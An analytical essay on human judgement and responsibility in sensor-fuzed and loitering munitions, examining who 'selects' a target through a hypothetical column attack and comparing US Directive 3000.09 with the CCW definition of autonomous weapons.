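# Human judgement and responsibility for target selection in semi-autonomous munitions

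## The weapons and who decides what

A sensor-fuzed munition is a weapon that a person releases but that fires only when its sensors detect an object matching stored criteria. The most common kind attacks vehicles. An aircraft, gun or rocket launcher sends a container over an area, where it releases several smaller munitions, called submunitions. Each submunition searches part of that area for an object with the heat or shape of an armoured vehicle. If it detects one, it fires at it; otherwise it destroys itself. The person who released the container chose the place and time, usually with some reason to expect enemy vehicles there, but did not choose which vehicle each submunition would strike.

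Munitions that finish an attack by themselves have existed for more than eighty years. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, traces the American ones back to a 1943 torpedo that steered towards the noise of German submarines. Submunitions that search for tanks date from the later Cold War, when planners wanted to stop large armoured forces with a few aircraft or guns. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021), by the arms specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones, examines five types, from the United States, Germany, Russia and a Swedish-French partnership, and notes that China has developed several more.

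A soldier with a rifle sees a vehicle, judges it a lawful target, aims and fires, all within a few seconds. A sensor-fuzed munition divides these acts among engineers, planning staff, an aircrew or gun crew, and sensors, sometimes with decades between the first contribution and the last. The law of war and military policy both place duties on people, so it matters who decided what. Governments and lawyers disagree on whether the person or the weapon "selects" the target in such an attack.

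### The basic terms

Richard Moyes's discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, sorts weapons by what their user has to specify. With a rifle or an ordinary shell or bomb, the user judges that the target is at a particular spot and specifies where and when force will land. Other weapons apply force to a "what". Their user sets limits of space and time, and force lands wherever and whenever the sensors detect the right signal within those limits.

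A target profile is the stored description of the signal a weapon is meant to respond to. For many landmines it is a weight on a pressure plate. For some torpedoes it is a sound, and for sensor-fuzed anti-tank weapons it is usually a pattern of heat, often combined with a shape or a radar return. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), uses the same term and calls such profiles "generalized" because they describe a type of object rather than a particular one.

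A weapon's target profile is rarely the same as what its user wants to hit. Article 36 draws the two as overlapping circles, one for everything that would set the weapon off and the other for everything the user means to attack. If designers draw the profile narrowly, the weapon will fail to recognise some real targets, since a tank may not look quite as expected, and if they draw it broadly, it will include other things as well. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that responds to engine heat in general. A commander may intend to attack only armoured vehicles, but every civilian vehicle with a warm engine also fits the profile. A commander who does not know this cannot sensibly judge the danger to civilians.

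The search area is the ground, sea or airspace within which a released munition can find and strike something. Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon can strike. For a bomb or shell, this is normally release or firing. The operator is the person who releases or operates the weapon, and the commander is the person who plans or orders the attack. One person can be both, such as a pilot on patrol who comes across a target and has the authority to attack it. More often they are two people in different places with different information.

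### One attack with the CBU-105

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American air-dropped bomb made by Textron Systems. The United States first used it in combat in Iraq in 2003. The country has since stopped buying cluster munitions but keeps its existing stock for deterrence on the Korean Peninsula, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's reference entry, *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*. An attack with the weapon proceeds as follows.

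Designers make their decisions years before the weapon is used. They choose the sensors, which combinations of heat and shape will count as a vehicle, and what happens to a warhead that finds none. Jenzen-Jones traces patents for the submunitions back to at least 1979, twenty-four years before the first combat use. The designers could know a good deal about tanks, but they could not know on which road or day the weapon would be used, or what traffic would be there.

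For a given mission, a commander then decides whether enemy armour in some place is worth attacking and whether this bomb is the right means. Choosing the bomb also largely settles the target type, because the commander accepts the designers' target profile with it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the weapon's purpose as attacking massed armour "and ground vehicles", a wider class than tanks. The commander must also judge what else is in the area. The decision to attack can be quite broad. Near Kirkuk in April 2003, an air controller with US special forces asked for sixteen CBU-105s against armoured vehicles, guns, supply vehicles and troops spread along a four-kilometre ridgeline.

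The aircrew are the operators. They, or the controller directing them, choose the aim point and the moment of release, which activates the weapon. Anyone with the authority can call off the attack before release. A guidance kit on the tail then corrects for wind and steers the bomb to the aim point people have already chosen. The CBU-105 is a "fire and forget" weapon, which *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines as one that nobody can retarget or recall after launch.

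Over the target area, the casing opens and ejects ten canisters, which descend by parachute. Each canister then spins and throws out four disc-shaped warheads, so one bomb releases forty. This sequence is mechanical, and no one makes any decisions during it. Jenzen-Jones notes that a warhead cannot arm unless its canister has gone through the proper steps.

Each warhead scans its own patch of ground as it falls. One sensor registers heat and another uses a laser to register shape. A processor checks whether the readings fall within the limits of the stored profile, which is a decision only in a minimal sense, if at all. Each of the forty warheads runs this check separately, and no human sees the results.

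On a match, the warhead fires a slug of metal down into the vehicle. It also throws out a ring of smaller fragments, which Jenzen-Jones says widen the lethal area against people and unarmoured vehicles near the main target. A civilian lorry beside a tank could therefore suffer without ever matching the profile. A warhead that finds no match destroys itself within seconds, and if that fails, its battery soon runs down and leaves it inert. (The manufacturer's promises on this point have not fully held up in combat.)

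One bomb covers an area of about 500 by 1,200 feet, or some 5.6 hectares, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Work gives 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 7 hectares, and adds that a higher release extends the coverage to 15 acres, although 15 acres is slightly less, at about 6.1 hectares. The figures are evidently approximate, but the area is roughly that of eight to ten football pitches.

Scharre and Horowitz recommend asking which tasks people perform and which the machine performs, rather than how autonomous a weapon is in general. Their list of tasks includes finding, identifying and prioritising targets, choosing specific ones, timing the shot and homing in. For the CBU-105, the division is fairly clear. The designers and the commander together decide the type of object to attack. The commander and the operator decide the area and the time, and therefore the group of vehicles under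 attack, if there is a group and somebody has seen it. Which individual vehicles are hit depends on the sensors and on where each warhead happens to come down, so if the bomb destroys five vehicles in a column of twelve, luck plays a large part in which five.

### Five other weapons

Other weapons divide the work along similar lines but set the limits in very different places.

BONUS, from Sweden and France, and SMArt 155, from Germany, are shells for ordinary 155 mm artillery. Each carries two submunitions. The gun crew, who are the operators, usually cannot see the target and rely on someone else's report of its location. A current BONUS submunition fires only when heat and three-dimensional shape both indicate a target, while SMArt combines heat sensing with radar.

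Brimstone is a British air-launched missile, and the mode its user selects determines which targeting decisions are left to the missile. *Brimstone*, a reference entry from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a direct mode, in which the pilot designates the target before launch, and an indirect mode for targets out of sight, in which the missile searches a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the operator using the indirect mode has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside the area and program the missile accordingly. After launch in that mode, no human is in the loop. The missile reportedly uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings.

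In *Brimstone* (2025), the manufacturer, MBDA, still advertises a fire-and-forget mode against several targets at once, alongside two modes that use a laser to mark the target. But UST Media reports that British rules of engagement over Syria and Iraq required someone to identify the target visually before launch, which ruled out the area search. A commander's rules can therefore give a person a choice that the hardware would otherwise have left to a sensor.

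Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small, expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive into. It targets air-defence radars. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous and independent". According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), Harpy flies to an assigned loitering area, searches for radio frequencies that people specified beforehand, and homes in on a matching emitter without immediate supervision. Operators of a newer version can also decide in advance whether it will attack a secondary target or ditch in a set place if it does not find its designated target. Many other loitering munitions now send pictures to an operator who approves the strike and can stop it, so Watts and Bode's companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*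 (2023), distinguishes them from Harpy.

CAPTOR was an American Cold War naval mine, a torpedo in a capsule moored to the deep ocean floor. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 Captor Mine*, a page by veterans of a US Navy patrol squadron, says that the mine lay dormant until its acoustic system detected a hostile submarine, and that it did not respond to surface ships or the acoustic signatures of friendly submarines. CAPTOR is now out of service. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the US Navy is developing a successor called Hammerhead.

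| Weapon | Target profile | Search area | Time from activation to strike | Recall after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS | Heat and 3-D shape of an armoured vehicle | About 3.2 hectares | The shell's flight, then a few seconds of search | No |
| SMArt 155 | Heat and radar signature of an armoured vehicle | About 3.5 hectares | The shell's flight, then a short descent by parachute | No |
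| Brimstone (area search) | Radar image of an armoured vehicle | A box that the operator programs before launch | The missile's flight, probably a minute or two | No, though its laser modes keep an operator involved |
| Harpy | Radio emissions of an air-defence radar | An assigned loitering area, up to some 200 km away | Up to several hours | Not in the original; IAI later developed a datalink |
| CAPTOR | Sound of a hostile submarine | Water within range of the moored mine's sonar | Open-ended | No human intervention after activation |

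The times differ far more than anything else in the table. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that attacks the same kind of radar. HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours. (Watts and Bode give nine hours, possibly for a later version.) A person who launches HARM has normally just learned that a radar is switched on, whereas a person who launches Harpy may only expect that one will be, and much can change during the search. Atherton likens Harpy to a mine in the air, which seems right, except that fuel limits how long Harpy can stay there.

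The US military has also set its own limits based on time and area in the past. Work recounts that LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, passed its tests, but defence officials declined to field it. They thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

The danger posed by the weapons in the table depends on their targets and surroundings as well as their search time. CAPTOR waited longest, but Work considers its risk of a wrong strike to have been extremely low, since there were no civilian objects in the deep water where it operated and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Harpy is similar in that few civilians operate air-defence radars. The ICRC observes that weapons of this kind have mostly been limited to targets such as missiles, radars and warships,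 in places without civilians. Land vehicles are harder to distinguish because civilian vehicles also have hot engines and use the same roads as armies. Short search times help, but the sensor has to rule out more objects, and older sensor-fuzed submunitions have only a limited ability to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

### The column case

Three versions of one example show what the operator's knowledge contributes. In each, the operator uses a CBU-105 with the same forty warheads and target profile against a column of enemy armoured vehicles on a road, and a civilian lorry may also be present.

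In version A, the operator sees the armoured column and releases the weapon at once. The operator has seen the group, knows roughly how many vehicles it contains and has had some chance to notice a lorry among them, but has not assigned warheads to individual vehicles. Little can change before the warheads begin to scan. Scharre and Horowitz describe this as the normal way to use guided weapons that acquire their target after launch. The user keeps the sensor's view narrow and its search brief, so that only the intended targets should come into view.

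In version B, somebody reported the column 20 minutes ago, and it may have dispersed. The operator has a position and a description that were accurate when reported. If the column has been moving at 30 km/h, it could be 10 km away in any direction, within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The bomb covers roughly 0.06 or 0.07 square kilometres. Even if the vehicles kept to a single road, they could be anywhere along 20 km of it, and the bomb covers some 400 metres. An operator who releases on the reported position will therefore quite likely hit nothing, and the forty warheads will destroy themselves over an empty road. Worse, something else may have driven into the search area since the report.

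In B, the operator can look again by aircraft or drone, and if the column is still there, the case becomes A. Alternatively, the commander can choose a weapon that searches for longer. The US Navy once had such a weapon, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile. As Work describes it, the missile flew to where the enemy ship was expected to be and, if it found nothing, searched the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. This compensates for the age of the report, but a sensor that sweeps a larger area also passes over more things besides the target.

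In version C, nobody has seen any enemy vehicles. The operator releases the bomb over this road because intelligence suggests that enemy vehicles will use it, and has chosen only a class of object and a place. If the bomb strikes a vehicle, the vehicle's only connection to anyone's judgement about the enemy is that it matched the profile. A commander who lays a minefield is in much the same position, although a minefield lasts far longer.

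Suppose, for illustration, that the warheads fire at nine out of ten armoured vehicles they scan, and mistakenly at one out of ten lorries. In A, with ten armoured vehicles and one lorry on the road, they would strike on average nine armoured vehicles and a tenth of a lorry, so about 1 per cent of the objects struck would be civilian. In C, if the enemy has not come and the lorry is alone on the road, any strike is a mistake. The lorry runs the same one-in-ten risk in both versions, but they differ in whether there is any military gain to set against that risk, and in whether a person had the chance to notice the lorry and hold off. B can turn out like either, and the operator does not know which at the moment of release. A better sensor would reduce the danger to the lorry in all three versions, but it would not show the operator, before release, whether the column is still on the road.

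## What it means to select a target

If a CBU-105 destroys five vehicles in a column of twelve, whether the operator or the munition "selected" those five depends on what "select" means. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that most definitions of an autonomous weapon rely on the word, but there is no authoritative account of what it covers.

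Writers use "select" loosely. Work uses it at two levels for the same bomb, saying that a human selects the group of targets and each submunition then selects a vehicle within that group. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats selection as locating an object and the decision whether to attack it as part of "engagement". On that usage, an air-defence radar that detects an airliner has already selected it, though detection alone is hardly what people worry about.

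### The argument that the munition selects

This argument needs only the everyday meaning of the word and some facts about the attack.

1. To select is to choose among alternatives, taking one and passing over others.
2. Several vehicles were in the search area, and the warheads hit some of them.
3. The operator chose a place, a time and a type of object, or at most a group. Nothing the operator did favoured this vehicle over the one behind it.
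4. What set this vehicle apart was that a sensor passed over it and the readings fell within the stored limits.
5. So the munition selected it.

Both law and dictionaries support the first premise. As Sari notes, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, refers to selecting a target when attackers can choose between several military objectives. The third premise follows from Article 36's account of weapons whose user sets only the limits of the search.

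Mark Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the fullest defence of the view that the munition's computer makes the decision. He considers an anti-ship missile approaching an unidentified ship. Its computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database and score the match. The signals vary with the angle and the weather, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. The threshold for attack can be high, but if it required complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Whether to attack the ship therefore remains undecided until shortly before impact, when no person is in a position to decide, so the computer does. Gubrud considers this a decision in the ordinary engineering sense, which requires no free will.

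A sensor reading can explain which vehicle a CBU-105 warhead hit without showing that anything chose it. If two tanks stand side by side and the warhead drifts over the left one, the wind explains why that tank was hit as well as the sensor does. The warhead tests whatever is beneath it and fires on a match, without comparing one tank with another. Gubrud describes the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as identifying one ship to attack among several, which is a much better example of choosing.

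Someone who holds that the munition selects its target could argue that separating matches from non-matches is already a choice among alternatives. That seems right, but the choice is between types of object, such as a tank and a lorry, rather than between individual tanks.

### The argument that the operator selects

The opposing argument starts from a different idea of selection.

1. To select a target is to decide that something should be attacked.
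2. People fixed the description of what should be attacked, and a person decided to strike whatever met it in this place at this time.
3. The sensor only checks whether an object meets the description. It cannot revise the description or add a reason of its own.
4. Carrying out a description that somebody else fixed is not selecting. A builder who buys a sieve with a 20 mm mesh has chosen the size of the gravel, and the sieve has chosen nothing.
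5. So the operator, together with whoever else fixed the description, selected the target.

The first premise also has some legal support. Sari cites a 2019 International Criminal Court judgment that treated selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack as acts of the same kind. In an exchange with Gubrud, Scharre and Horowitz wanted to focus on the human's decision and avoid using "decision" for anything the weapon does, because the word raises murky questions about machine intelligence. *Warfare* takes a similar view of responsibility, treating today's weapons as tools even if switching on a device has replaced pulling a trigger.

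One problem with this argument is that it proves too much, as Heather Roff argued in a Duck of Minerva blog essay, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015). If a weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a human fixed its criteria in advance, then a weapon that learns its criteria might also count, because a human chose the training data. Roff also asks whether the operator is the programmer, the airman who pushes the button, or the commander who orders the airman to push it. This question applies to the CBU-105. Its designers set the target profile decades before an aircrew chose where to use it, so nobody made the whole choice that the second premise describes.

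It is harder to say what the operator selected when the weapon makes an error. Suppose a warhead mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank. If the operator selected everything that fits the profile, that included the lorry, which the operator did not know was there. If the operator selected only tanks, nobody selected the lorry, although a weapon detected it and fired at it. Gubrud asks whether the "real target" in such a case is the image the weapon aims at, the military object somebody had in mind, or the person who gets shot. A defender would probably say that nobody selected the lorry, just as nobody selects the victim of a ricochet, but the comparison is imperfect because a ricochet does not respond to what it hits.

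### Choosing a class and choosing an individual

Both arguments draw on an ambiguity. "The operator chose a tank to destroy" can mean that the operator picked out a particular tank, or that the operator decided that some tank or other should be destroyed. To pick out a particular tank, the operator needs something that singles it out, such as sight of it or a radar track. An operator who decides only that some tank should be destroyed needs just a description, and may not know whether any tank is there. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a mixed case, in which a human first frames the selection and the weapon then decides on the specific target.

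Paul Scharre had helped shape US policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), he distinguished weapons by whether a person chose the specific target or group of targets or left that choice to the weapon.

A pilot may fire a missile at an enemy aircraft too far away to see, relying only on radar data, identification signals and a general grasp of the situation. The missile may not lock on to anything at launch, but instead fly to a point in space and then turn on its seeker. Scharre still considers the pilot to have chosen the target, because the pilot judged this aircraft a proper one to attack and timed the shot so that nothing else should be in the seeker's view. A person who launches a Harpy believes that there are enemy radars in an area but does not know which ones it will strike, so the Harpy selects the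 target. A Harpy's seeker may work in much the same way as an ordinary anti-radar missile's, but the operators of the two weapons have made different decisions.

Either the pilot or the sensor-fuzed weapon can select the targets. According to Scharre, a pilot who sees a group of enemy vehicles and judges it a proper target has selected that group, even without assigning warheads to individual vehicles. If the pilot released the same bomb without knowing of any specific vehicles, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. Who selects the target therefore depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its design.

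How specific a group has to be is less clear. A column on 400 metres of road is obviously a group. The armour, guns, supply vehicles and troops along four kilometres of ridge near Kirkuk are a harder case, and if all the tanks in a province counted as one group, the distinction would be meaningless. Scharre sets no limit, but he says groups matter because a pilot who is aware of a particular group can judge whether attacking it is appropriate. This suggests that a group is specific enough if the operator knows enough about its members to make one judgement that covers them all.

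### Selection as a process

Both arguments also assume that selection happens at about the time somebody releases the weapon. Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, rejects this. The study draws on targeting courses and exercises, and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. It describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap or run backwards:

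1. A commander turns political aims into military tasks.
2. Staff develop possible targets and rank them.
3. Staff match targets with weapons or other means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the results.

Forces do not fire until the fifth phase of NATO's targeting cycle, and by then people have ruled out most of the possible targets. Selection begins before the first phase, when NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ground forces.

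In Ekelhof's account, most of the work of selecting a target happens in the second phase, before the weapon is launched. Analysts study how an enemy system fits together and where it is vulnerable, which can take months. Other staff check the intelligence, and then whether each target serves the commander's aims and is lawful to attack. A board that includes legal advisers reviews the remaining targets, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends them. One Pentagon intelligence specialist estimated that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

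Sari uses the same material to describe selection as progressive narrowing. A large pool of candidates passes through a series of political, operational, legal and intelligence filters. Candidates that pass move from one list to the next, while others end up on a restricted list or a no-strike list. Just before an attack, the unit must still confirm that the object in front of it is the target others approved. Forces shorten these steps for targets that appear unexpectedly, such as a column a patrol comes across, but the filters are similar. In principle, a person or a machine could apply any of these filters.

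If people have applied every filter before launch and the weapon only reaches a known target, the weapon selects nothing. If people choose a category of target and the weapon searches an area for targets in that category, as Harpy does, the weapon performs part of the selection. Sari considers it currently unrealistic for a deployed weapon to carry out the whole selection process itself.

Governments have argued over how much of this process the word "select" should cover, mainly in the expert group on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2015 the ICRC took the view that selecting a target includes finding and recognising it. On a narrower reading, selecting is only the choice that follows. In 2018 Britain said that Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, could detect a target from parameters that people had set but could not both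 detect and select one by its own reasoning.

Sari argues that on either reading people do some of the selecting, even with an autonomous weapon, because they choose the target sets and approve the profile before activation. He prefers the inclusive reading. If selection meant only the final approval, a person who approved a machine's proposals without scrutiny would count as having selected the targets.

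The process account also has a weakness. If a council selects targets by approving "ground forces" as a target set, then dozens of people helped select a vehicle that none of them knew existed. Ekelhof accepts that responsibility for critical decisions is spread across the whole process, and that each decision limits the ones after it. The account remains useful only if it distinguishes between the stages. Sari does this by treating confirmation of the particular object as a separate step, which someone or something has to perform however much earlier decisions have narrowed the options.

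### Five cases

The table applies the two arguments and the process account to five cases. The sentry is a human soldier with orders to fire on any tank that passes.

| Case | If picking out the individual is selecting | If fixing the description is selecting | If selection is staged narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided artillery barrage | Nobody selects the objects hit | The commander selects | People narrow to an area, and chance does the rest |
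| Sea mine | The mine selects | The minelayer selects | People choose the waters and the trigger; the mine responds to a ship |
| Missile locked on one tank before launch | The operator selects | The operator selects | People finish the narrowing before launch |
| Sentry | The sentry selects | The officer who gave the order selects | The officer narrows to a class, the sentry to an individual |
| Column, version A | The munition selects | The operator selects | The operator narrows to an observed group, the sensors to individuals |
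| Column, version B | The munition selects | The operator selects | The operator relies on a group that somebody observed 20 minutes ago |
| Column, version C | The munition selects | The operator selects | The operator narrows to a class and a place, the sensors to individuals |

In a barrage, gunners might shell a wood where a scout has reported tanks. No sensor distinguishes one object from another, so on the first argument nobody selects what the shells hit. Adding a sensor that ignores most lorries would then create a machine that selects targets, even though fewer lorries would burn. Unguided weapons could be very inaccurate. According to Work, half the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets. A circle of that radius covers about 3.2 square kilometres, some fifty times the area covered by one CBU-105. Defenders of the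 argument can reply that who selects a target and how much harm follows are separate questions. US policy on autonomy in weapons does exclude unguided munitions, as shown in the text reproduced by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023).

Applied to a sea mine, the second argument has the odd implication that the minelayer "selects" a ship that may still have been in the shipyard when the mine was laid. Yet many people are reluctant to say that a mine selects anything. Sari says that mines typically just react, without applying criteria or comparing anything. That description fits a mine that explodes on contact but not CAPTOR, which responded only to submarines. Scharre sets ordinary mines aside because they are simple and predictable and somebody knows where they are, but he accepts that a mine that releases a torpedo is in effect selecting targets. Predictability is a good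 reason to worry less about a mine, but it does not show that a person picked the ship. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the usual definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention, covers even landmines.

All three accounts agree about the missile if it locks on before launch. They differ if it is fired at one tank and locks on later. Gubrud counts such a missile as autonomous because it has to find the target without help, and he accepts that many weapons already in service are therefore autonomous too. A treaty could exempt or limit them by type. In a statement published by CNAS (2015), Scharre told the CCW meeting that humans remain in control of what these missiles destroy, because people launch each one at a specific target. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the Wren, a German homing torpedo of the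 Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it, and the torpedo's seeker switched on after 400 metres to correct the aim. It seems strained to say that the Wren selected the ship.

Suppose an officer ordered a soldier to watch a road and fire on any tank, and the soldier recognised a tank and fired. If fixing the description counts as selecting the target, then the officer selected the tank and the soldier did not. Few people would accept that. Defenders can reply that a soldier, unlike a sensor, may notice that the tank is surrendering and hold fire. This is a good answer, but it contradicts the original argument by making selection depend on judgement about the particular tank, which the officer did not exercise. The first argument correctly implies that the soldier selected the tank, but it does not distinguish the soldier from an automatic gun with the same instruction.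 Lundgren and Wood find the same fault in the usual definition, which could cover human soldiers, and they restrict their own to machines.

In version A of the column example, it would be misleading to say only that the munition selected the vehicles, since the operator saw the column and decided to attack it. Gubrud would reply that a weapon that does what its user wanted has still acted without further human intervention. Version C is a problem for the view that the operator selects the targets, because it implies that the operator selected vehicles that nobody had seen and that might not have existed.

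Version B is hard to classify under Scharre's distinction. The operator has a specific group in mind, so judged by intention this looks like human selection. But if that column has left and another convoy has taken its place, the bomb attacks a group the operator did not select. Scharre thought it would be hard to use the sensor-fuzed weapon against anything but a known group, because its flight is so short. In B, however, the delay comes before release, so the short flight does not reduce it. Scharre and Horowitz treat a narrow, brief search as normal practice, which suggests a stricter test. B fails that test unless somebody looks at the road again.

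The process account fits all three versions, but it does not establish which of them is acceptable. A rule that requires human selection must specify how far people have to narrow the choice before activation. The expert group's draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes a system from its description of autonomous weapons when personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets". This wording would probably exclude the CBU-105 from the description as used in A, but not as used in C. For B, it depends on whether an operator can determine a group of targets from a 20-minute-old report.

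## How official definitions divide semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

American policy makes nearly the same distinction as Scharre, between a person choosing a particular group of targets and a person leaving that choice to the weapon. The US Department of Defense set out this distinction in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed on its own definition, with very similar language about groups. But the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend to do with it, while the CCW definition depends on what a weapon can do, so the CBU-105 can be classified differently under the two.

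### The American definitions

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody activates it, it can select targets and engage them with no more input from an operator. The definition covers such a system even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets or groups to attack.

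A specific target group is a "discrete group of potential targets". The department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. An operator who picks the twelve tanks on a certain road has therefore selected a specific target group, but one who picks "T-72 tanks" has not, however reliably the sensor can recognise them.

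Adding a place and a time, as in "whatever tanks are on this road at three o'clock", does not turn a class into a group, even though it marks out a definite set of vehicles. If it did, a Harpy would also be semi-autonomous, since its operator specifies a type of target, an area and a period. The department's examples all suggest a group that somebody already knows to exist. They also suggest vehicles, aircraft or ships that move together, so it is doubtful whether the troops, guns and supply vehicles spread along four kilometres of ridge near Kirkuk would count. The directive does not limit how large or scattered a group may be.

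Many guided munitions look for their target only after launch, so the operator cannot specify the exact object the seeker will find. The department still classes these "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, but only if their users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the area a seeker can search when it switches on, which for a CBU-105 warhead is the patch of ground beneath it.

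The condition concerns how people use a munition, so nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether it is met. It applies when the seeker switches on, so an operator cannot satisfy it just by knowing where the enemy was some time earlier.

"Maximize" is a weak requirement, however, because it sets no minimum. In version B of the column case, the column could be anywhere along 20 km of road, and the bomb covers about 400 metres. If every position is equally likely, a bomb on the reported spot has about a 2 per cent chance of covering any given vehicle in the column. A crew that could have sent a drone to look but did not has clearly failed to maximise the probability. A crew without a drone might argue that 2 per cent was the best it could do. If that were enough, the condition would exclude very little. A sensible reading would also require the probability to be high, but the department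 gives no figure.

### The column case under the directive

Version A is the easiest to classify. It is a semi-autonomous use because the operator has seen a particular formation and releases the bomb while the formation is still there. The classification does not change if a warhead hits a civilian lorry. The department would call that strike an "unintended engagement", its term for any use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The directive requires designers to reduce the probability of such strikes to an acceptable level, but not to zero.

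In version C the operator has chosen only a class of vehicle and a place, so the bomb functions as an autonomous weapon. Version B is semi-autonomous if the crew checks the road again and finds the column. If the crew does not check, the classification depends on how high a probability is needed to meet the department's condition.

Read literally, the two definitions overlap. The CBU-105 is meant for groups that an operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous. But if a crew releases it over a road that nobody has looked at, it can engage vehicles that nobody has selected, which makes it autonomous. The department classifies weapons by their intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. The directive also makes the heads of US combatant commands responsible for ensuring that their forces do not use such a weapon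 autonomously without specific approval. So an American commander who wanted to use the CBU-105 as in C could not rely on its usual classification as semi-autonomous.

### What the label changes

Under the directive, whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous mainly determines who has to approve it. The directive bans neither kind. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and both must go through testing and legal review. Both must also finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The CBU-105 stops, since its warheads destroy themselves.

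Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before US forces receive them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve development. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, that the design and the planned use take account of the risk to objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those approved.

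A semi-autonomous weapon goes through the ordinary procurement process, but officials must record why it does not need the senior review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from that review. The largest exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises the systems and they fire at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

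The directive does not apply to mines or unguided munitions. CAPTOR, the torpedo mine, would therefore be exempt from the review, even though it could wait far longer for a target than a Harpy.

A developer who can describe a weapon as semi-autonomous therefore avoids two rounds of approval at the top of the department. This gives the developer a reason to describe a target group broadly, especially because the classification depends on the weapon's intended use, which the developer helps to write down.

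### Criticism and defence

Gubrud criticizes the whole category. He counts any weapon that finds its own target after launch as autonomous, so in his view the directive classifies autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous. For example, if an operator selects a flotilla and the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile picks one ship from it, the directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous because a flotilla is a specific target group, even though a machine chose the ship.

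Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for policy on emerging capabilities when the department reissued the directive, had earlier joined Scharre in defending a distinction of this kind against Gubrud. They argued that the human decision to attack is what matters. This is a good defence of version A, where the operator has judged the whole column to be a proper target and it matters little which five of the twelve vehicles the warheads hit. The defence is weaker when the members of a group differ in important ways, as when one ship in a flotilla is a hospital ship, because a judgement about the group then does not settle whether each member is a lawful target.

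Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* accepts the categories but criticises the department for not explaining how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. Its example closely resembles version B. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article leaves open whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, but suggests that doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgement.

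The drones create a difficulty that the CBU-105 does not, because they can follow the tanks. They can only recognise tanks in general, so unless they tracked each one as the formation broke up, they cannot distinguish its tanks from others in the area. In practice they would be searching for a class of target, which seems enough to make the attack autonomous under the directive. This holds even though an operator selected a specific group at the start and might reasonably say that each scattered tank is still one of those selected.

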